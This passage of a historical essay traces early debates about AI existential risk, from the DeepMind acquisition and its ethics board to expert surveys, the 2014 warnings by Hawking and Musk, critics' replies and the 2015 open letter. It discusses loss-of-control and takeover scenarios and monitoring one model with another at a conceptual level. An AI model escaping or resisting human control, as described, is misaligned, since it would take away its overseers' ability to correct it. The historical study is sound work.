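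Page made one good point that Musk doesn't seem to have answered. If machines can have experiences, we might wrong them by confining them or designing their wishes to suit us. Chalmers took this seriously enough to be reluctant to switch off a simulated world. This is a reason to find out which machines are conscious before building billions of them, which would also delay the utopia Page wanted.

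Musk, who called himself pro-human, has since moved somewhat closer to Page's view and now talks about preserving digital minds as well as biological ones. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* interprets one of his 2025 posts to mean that, after more than a decade of trying, he had given up on reconciling a human future with superintelligence.

### How Google bought DeepMind

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought that was the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. According to *Ego, Fear and Money*, he changed his mind when big companies began to compete for AI researchers. In late 2012 the Chinese internet company Baidu offered $12 million to Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, whose neural network had just made a breakthrough in recognising images. Hinton held an auction instead. DeepMind entered but soon dropped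 out, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he wanted to work for Google.

Google had thus spent about 20 times as much on three researchers as Thiel first invested in all of DeepMind (roughly $2.25 million, according to the same newspaper). If DeepMind could not afford to hire at such prices, it would also struggle to keep the people it had.

Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company. The founders set two conditions:

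- Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.
- An independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee its AGI technology.

Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but would not agree to their conditions. Google agreed to them and offered $650 million. That matches the Observer's figure of £400 million at the exchange rate of the time, but Fortune gives $500 million. If the Facebook story is right, the founders gave up money to get their safeguards, which is better evidence that they were sincere about them than anything they have said since.

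When Musk heard about the deal at the end of 2013, he and Luke Nosek, who had championed DeepMind at Founders Fund, tried to raise the money to stop it. According to Isaacson, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet at a Los Angeles party, talking to Hassabis on Skype. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry."

Hassabis turned down Musk and Nosek because, in Mallaby's account, Musk had no serious computing power. Musk himself testified that Google had all the computers. Google also had the money, which Musk and Nosek were still looking for, and had accepted the two conditions. Hassabis wanted to build AGI and had little reason to think Musk would help him do it more safely.

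Musk warned against Larry Page controlling the future of AI, but his own plan would have put DeepMind under his influence. It is hard to see how that would have solved the problem of one man having control. By 2015 he had a more principled answer. Over dinner, he and Altman discussed whether a few AI systems under big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and decided that many systems would keep one another in check. This was why Musk wanted OpenAI to publish its code.

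That is a reasonable defence against a bad owner. It protects much less against the danger that worried Musk at the party, a machine that escapes everyone's control, because publishing the code gives a copy to careless people as well as careful ones. It also assumes that the systems would be about equally strong, which Hanson expected and Yudkowsky did not.

### What became of the safeguards

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. This was about nineteen months after Google announced the purchase and four weeks after the party in Napa. According to Isaacson, those present included Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Musk concluded that the board was a sham, and it never met again.

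Isaacson writes that Musk started looking for other ways to counter Google, including the meeting with Obama in May 2015, because the board had disappointed him. But if the August date in *Ego, Fear and Money* is right, the board had not yet met when Musk met Obama.

The board was not very independent. Page and Schmidt ran the company it was supposed to restrain, and Hassabis ran the laboratory. The outsiders had conflicts of their own, since Musk and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI by December. Few people understand AGI, have no stake in it and will tell Google what to do. The founders also had little power to insist on independence once Google owned DeepMind. They could have refused to sign before the sale, but afterwards they could only complain or resign.

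They spent several years trying to get some of that power back. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had asked Google for a legal structure that would make it more independent, and that Google had ended the talks. In 2023, after ChatGPT had caught it by surprise, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group. DeepMind, which was supposed to keep AGI under separate supervision, became the centre of Google's AI business.

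The military condition seemed to be followed better at first. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Hassabis co-signed the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In December 2025 the Pentagon gave its staff access to Gemini, the model that Google DeepMind develops.

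Nobody has published the 2014 agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke it or the founders agreed to change it. But neither condition still does what *Ego, Fear and Money* says the founders wanted. The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would do part of the job he once gave to the ethics board, and would cover his competitors as well as Google.

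## What did other AI researchers think, and how did the warnings become public?

Before 2015, most AI researchers expected human-level AI later than Legg did, if they expected it at all, and few took seriously the idea that it might kill everyone. An expert panel, a series of email interviews and a survey record what some of them thought between 2008 and 2013. In 2014 several famous people publicised the warnings, and by January 2015 some of the sceptics had signed a letter asking for research on the problem.

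### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He asked a group of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members of the group, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. They met in late February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms.

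That August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group that looked at these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

The report never gives that explanation. It contains no probabilities and doesn't say which step of Good's argument fails. It comes closest when it compares AI with biology in 1975, when biologists had recently halted some experiments because their field was moving so fast. AI, by contrast, had progressed smoothly, and some AI researchers found the pace disappointing. That pace is a reason to expect human-level AI late, but it has no bearing on whether people could control it. Some panel members did want researchers to define "intelligence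 explosion" better and work out how likely the different versions were. The panel also wanted better ways to check in advance what a complex system might do, which is close to what Wiener had asked for in 1960.

The panel was more alert to crime. It warned that malicious software might one day learn about its victims from their data and then act in secret, though the panelists knew of no case so far. According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), they also asked what a criminal could do with a program that could pass for a human speaker. Fraudsters now clone people's voices to steal money from their relatives.

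The New York Times headline suggested nearly the opposite of what the panel had concluded about superintelligence. Horvitz told the newspaper that technologists were replacing religion, and that their ideas had something in common with the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will suddenly rise to heaven. This resemblance may explain why the idea of superintelligence appeals to people, but it can't show that the idea is false.

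Five years later, Selman, one of the co-chairs, wrote in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers now saw progress as accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machines had begun to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written programs for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply the facts about the world, and machine perception could now do so. This advance came from neural networks, which combined ideas from the 1980s with far more data and computing power. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

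His admission weakens the case for the panel's scepticism. People who were surprised by the last big advance probably can't tell how far off the next one is, though their guesses could be too early or too late. Selman's example of an unsolved problem was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam." A program had to work out whether the ball or the table was made of Styrofoam, which today's chatbots can do easily.

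Selman still saw no agreement on what to do. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the technology behind them would be much harder. He preferred safeguards, such as separate AI modules that monitor a running system. Companies now do something similar when they use one model to monitor another.

### Asking the experts by email

Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, took a more direct approach and wrote to people one at a time. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, reproduces his email and the final version of his questions. Kruel told each recipient that he wanted their opinion "as a noted expert", that he was not a journalist, and that he was writing for a community blog. He then asked:

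1. By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that is roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming?
2. How much harder would it be to go from there to an AI that is substantially better than humans?
3. Will AI ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research?
4. How likely is an AI with professional human-level ability to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years?
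5. How important is it to study the risks before trying to build such an AI?
6. If somebody builds an AI that can modify itself and is not provably safe, how likely is human extinction within 100 years?

Thirty-six people answered between 2011 and 2013, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier as well as AI researchers. Kruel chose whom to ask, and only those who replied appear in the series. He also changed the questions over time. Legg, for instance, answered an earlier version about "badly done AI" that had no 100-year limit. The answers therefore shouldn't be averaged or treated as a poll, and are most useful for the reasons people gave.

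Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of the field at Stanford, gave an even chance that AI could do about 80% of human jobs by 2050. He thought a human-level machine had a 50% chance of becoming massively superhuman within days, and a 90% chance within five years. Although he accepted most of Good's argument, he put the probability of AI wiping us out this century at 0.01%. Legg's lowest figure for extinction soon after human-level AI was 5%, 500 times as high, although Legg was much less sure that rapid self-improvement was possible.

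Michael Littman, an American specialist in reinforcement learning, gave 2062 as his even-odds date and thought the chance of rapid self-improvement was essentially zero. He doubted that a machine could become much more intelligent by examining itself. In his view, intelligence comes from trying things in the world and seeing what works. He thought a machine could use a simulation to come up with ideas but would need to test them in the real world.

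Littman's objection is one of the best to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It applies most clearly to subjects such as medicine, where an experiment can take years. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer by itself, and an AI improving its own code would do a lot of programming. But even that AI would have to train new versions of itself to see whether they were better, and training takes time and many chips.

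Schmidhuber was already looking forward to machines that would succeed us. Unlike Littman, he thought rapid self-improvement was quite likely within the next few decades, partly because he thought some of his own work was close to achieving it. He had designed the "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. When Kruel asked about extinction, he answered that the probability was low for the next few months. He was presumably joking, so his real estimate is unknown.

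### What the survey found, and who answered it

Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom carried out a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, partly for Bostrom's forthcoming book. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when there would be machines that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They sent about 550 invitations to four groups:

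- people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in 2011
- people at two conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
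| Philosophy and theory | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

Across all the groups, the median year for a 10% chance was 2022, and for a 90% chance it was 2075. Legg's date for a 50% chance, 2028, was twelve years earlier than the survey's overall median and twenty-two years earlier than the most-cited authors' median.

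The last column shows the average probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming that such machines would exist at some point. An average of 18% does not mean that 18% of the experts expected a catastrophe. If nine people answer 0% and one answers 80%, the average is 8%. Müller and Bostrom also reported a chance of about one in three of a bad outcome, but that figure includes 13% for outcomes that are only "on balance bad".

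These numbers depend heavily on who replied. People at the AGI conferences were a fifth of those invited but gave 42% of the replies, and they expected the earliest dates and were the most worried about catastrophe. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the overall probability of catastrophe from 18% to about 12%. Counting only the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who mostly do technical work, gives about 7%.

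Reweighting can't correct for the people who did not reply. If the 71 most-cited authors who did not reply all thought the chance of catastrophe was zero, the average for the whole most-cited group would be about 2% instead of 8%. If they were all as worried as the people at the AGI conferences, it would be about 19%. Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 non-respondents from two of the groups and got three more replies, too few to show what non-respondents thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told them that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time".

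The dates are probably also too early, because the averages leave out people who answered "never". For the 90% question, 28 people chose "never". Counting their answers as later than any date would push the median beyond 2075.

The most-cited authors agreed with the AAAI panel about speed. Their median probability that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years of reaching human level was only 5%, rising to 50% within thirty years. They were less complacent about the result, giving an existential catastrophe an 8% chance on average. That is a high risk for researchers to assign to the success of their own field, even if the true average was only 2%.

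The worry was already decades old. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from the early 1970s by Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer who had worked with Turing and Good during the war. Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

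The survey also asked which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, and those three together have produced today's leading systems. These experts were thus not especially good at predicting how AI would develop, which is a reason to be cautious about their dates and their probabilities of disaster.

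### The warnings reach the newspapers

A Johnny Depp film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer prompted Hawking, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek to write an article about AI. It appeared in the Huffington Post in April 2014 and in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) warned in the Independent version, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". The Huffington Post version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, includes their best-known line, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

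They complained mainly that the risks of AI were being neglected. Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* quotes them as writing that if a superior alien civilisation sent us a text message to say it would arrive in a few decades, we would not just reply that we would leave the lights on, yet this was roughly how the world was treating AI. Hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside a few small institutes, of which they named four, including Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute.

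The comparison makes the arrival of human-level machines sound too certain. Its aliens are definitely coming and have given a date, while the AAAI panel had doubted that anything similar was coming. The typical expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an even chance of human-level machines by 2040, so a more accurate message would have said that the aliens might arrive in a few decades. We would still want more than a few small institutes to prepare for that.

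Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the fullest version of the argument until then, came out that summer. People outside philosophy quickly began reading it, partly because Musk recommended it on Twitter in early August, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote one of the best critical reviews. He doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He also thought Bostrom had made it seem much harder than it is to give a machine decent ethics, and suggested a simple method:

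1. Choose some admirable people who are now dead, so that the machine cannot manipulate them.
2. Let the machine read everything known about them.
3. Tell it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

Bostrom's defenders could answer that the third step is the hard one. A machine can predict exactly what Gandhi would have disapproved of and still do it, an objection Yudkowsky had made to Hibbard in 2006. But Davis's method looks better now than it did in 2014. Companies train language models to follow principles written in ordinary English, with fair success, though the models still break them sometimes. Nobody knows whether the method would work on a machine that could overpower its makers.

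### Musk, Brooks and the demon

Musk gave the loudest and least precise warnings that year. In his CNBC interview in June, he brought up the *Terminator* films and said that nobody in the story had expected that outcome, but he could say little about how it might happen in reality. On 24 October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably our biggest existential threat and that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He said that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. He also said he was increasingly inclined to want regulators to oversee AI, perhaps internationally.

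Rodney Brooks replied on 10 November. He had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and he was then selling factory robots. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years." He argued that people had mistaken real progress in one part of AI for progress towards a machine that understands the world and wants things. He said that a program that can label a picture of a cat doesn't know what a cat is, and that faster computers would not change this. He thought that with spectacular luck, robots might have the intentions of a lizard in thirty years.

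This was a good description of the image-recognition programs of 2014 but a poor forecast, because much larger networks trained on text can now explain what a cat is, plan a day's programming and carry it out. People still argue about whether these systems understand or want anything in the sense that Brooks meant. But he was also replying to only part of the warning. Omohundro's chess robot isn't malevolent and doesn't need to know what it is like to want something, although Musk had encouraged the idea that the danger was malevolent AI by talking about demons.

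A few days later Musk made a more definite claim on Edge.org, a website where scientists debate one another. He wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was advancing, and that there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared from the site, but other people had already copied it. Musk was right that progress would be fast and that insiders could see it sooner, but no disaster of the kind he warned about had happened by November 2024. Brooks had greatly overestimated how long the technology would take.

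In the same Edge discussion, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who fear AI imagine it with the personality of an ambitious male ape. In his view, evolution made humans competitive, but intelligence is only the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, so a machine could be brilliant without wanting to dominate.

Russell explained there why the danger doesn't depend on such a wish. A system that optimises some quantities and ignores others will often push the ignored ones to extreme values. Suppose someone asks a machine to deliver a package 10 kilometres away as fast as possible. The trip takes 12 minutes at 50 kilometres an hour and 4 minutes at 150. The instruction gives no weight to pedestrians, so the machine endangers them to save 8 minutes, without any wish to harm them. Russell's argument works only when the machine can gain something by sacrificing what its instructions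 leave out, but that is very common for a machine that acts in the world, and the argument completely answers Pinker's objection.

In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race." Later that month Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI, made a different objection to such warnings. He thought people telling frightening stories about AI confused intelligence with autonomy, since a program can be very good at solving problems without setting itself any. His argument is much like Karnofsky's case for tools and has the same weakness, because people like to give their tools tasks.

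GiveWell looked for the best arguments against worrying about AI by reading the replies to Bostrom's book, writing to senior computer scientists and attending a conference on the subject. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) found the arguments on Edge representative of the critics' views and largely unconvincing. It agreed with Russell that many critics were arguing against fears of angry, conscious machines rather than fears of machines that faithfully pursue a badly chosen goal. GiveWell had no great loyalty to the people giving the warnings, since its co-founder Karnofsky had thoroughly criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012.

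GiveWell found its own reasons for doubt. For example, chess programs took decades to go from playing at the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone, which suggests that AI might pass through the human range slowly. GiveWell also thought narrower systems might change the world so much before AGI arrived that the risks would look quite different.

### What the later founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had said

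Apart from Musk, the people who later founded OpenAI and Anthropic had said little in public about existential risk by January 2015. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a short blog post called "AI" in 2014. Readers on frontpage, a site that copies discussions from the forum Hacker News, quote its most hopeful passage, in which computers become really good at doing and humans become really good at thinking. Altman also wondered whether we might not want to build conscious machines at all, but he did not warn of extinction in either remark.

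Altman expressed much more worry a year later. In February 2015, just after the period covered here, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* calls this one of the clearest explanations of the danger by anyone at an AGI company, though OpenAI did not exist yet. We can't tell from the record whether he had changed his mind or had already held this view in 2014 without publishing it.

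Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, later recalled in *My path to OpenAI* that he met very capable people in AI and, as he read more, became convinced that the technology was about to matter. There is no well-known public statement about extinction from before 2015 by Brockman or by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, though they may have discussed it in talks or forum posts that nobody has collected.

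For Anthropic, the best record is Dario Amodei's argument with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when Amodei was doing postdoctoral research in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published a summary that all the participants had approved, along with an edited and paraphrased transcript, so the wording may not be exactly what anyone said. Amodei was a sceptic on most of the points in dispute:

| Question | Amodei | Yudkowsky |
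|---|---|---|
| Might an AI fill the universe with smiley faces instead of making people happy? | Implausible | A kind of failure worth worrying about |
| Could people build a machine that only answers questions? | Relatively plausible | Really hard |
| Could people inspect what is going on inside such a machine? | Not too hard | Often opaque at first |
| Would people rally behind safety? | Relatively easily | No |

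Amodei doubted the first danger because he thought a machine would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, and he found it strange that its designers would then give it such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied much as he had to Hibbard in 2006, adding that the mistake would be the programmers', not the machine's. According to Open Philanthropy, Amodei also suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would fail first because they misunderstood how the world works. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but saw no reason why an unsafe one couldn't work.

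Amodei was right about machines that answer questions. Yudkowsky thought a question-answering machine without goals of its own might take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI, but chatbots became popular nine years after the conversation, when nobody had built a Friendly AI. Amodei was too hopeful about inspecting such machines. Researchers can now find some of the concepts that a language model uses, but nobody can fully work out why it gives a particular answer.

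Amodei was sceptical but still cautious. Yudkowsky imagined asking a machine what would happen if people shut it off, and getting the answer that tiny robots would consume the Earth in 19 years. Amodei said people should shut it off anyway, unless they had very good reason to trust its values and its honesty.

The other founders of Anthropic left no well-known warnings from this period either. One of them, Jack Clark, was still a journalist. On 4 February 2015 Bloomberg published "Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So", which he wrote with Dina Bass. The article reported other people's opinions, so it is not evidence of what Clark believed.

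### The open letter of January 2015

Karnofsky had sided with Amodei in thinking that people would rally behind safety fairly easily, and about fifteen months after that conversation many AI researchers did. In the first days of 2015, the Future of Life Institute circulated an open letter at its first conference, in Puerto Rico, and published it on 12 January. Its more than 150 initial signatories included Hawking, Musk, Russell, the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious, and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google.

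Tegmark wanted a text that both sides could accept. Some signatories considered superintelligence an existential risk. Others, such as Etzioni, thought one-sided press coverage was harming AI's reputation. The letter therefore devoted much of its four paragraphs to the benefits of AI, including the possible end of disease and poverty, and did not mention extinction. It called for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and said that they must "do what we want them to do".

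A twelve-page document that came with the letter was more specific. It covered jobs, privacy, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and divided the technical work into four problems:

- **Verification:** did I build the system right?
- **Validity:** did I build the right system?
- **Security:** can I stop other people from tampering with it?
- **Control:** if I built it wrong, can I fix it?

An engineer could work on any of these without believing in an intelligence explosion. A bank's loan program might pass verification because it contains no errors, but fail on validity because it turns down people who would have repaid. Wiener's bottle factory and the machine that makes molecular smiley faces also fail on validity. The document made the danger respectable to study by describing it as an extreme case of ordinary engineering problems.

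Superintelligence comes up near the end of the document, in a quotation from Horvitz that is its plainest statement of the risk. He wrote in 2014 that we could one day lose control of AI systems through the rise of superintelligences that do not act as humans wish, and he asked whether such outcomes were possible and what research would help. The passage comes from his plan for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that study back to the AAAI panel, the group of sceptics he had convened in 2008.

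Signing such a mild letter does not show that someone feared extinction. GiveWell was unsure how many signatories had meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. It argued that either answer was a reason for concern, because if they hadn't meant to, that would show that experts well placed to examine the question had not done so. The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. If experts haven't examined a danger, we don't know how large it is, which is a good reason to fund research but no reason to think a catastrophe is likely.

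Within days, Musk promised the institute $10 million for research grants. According to GiveWell, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million, so Musk's gift was about five times their combined annual budget.
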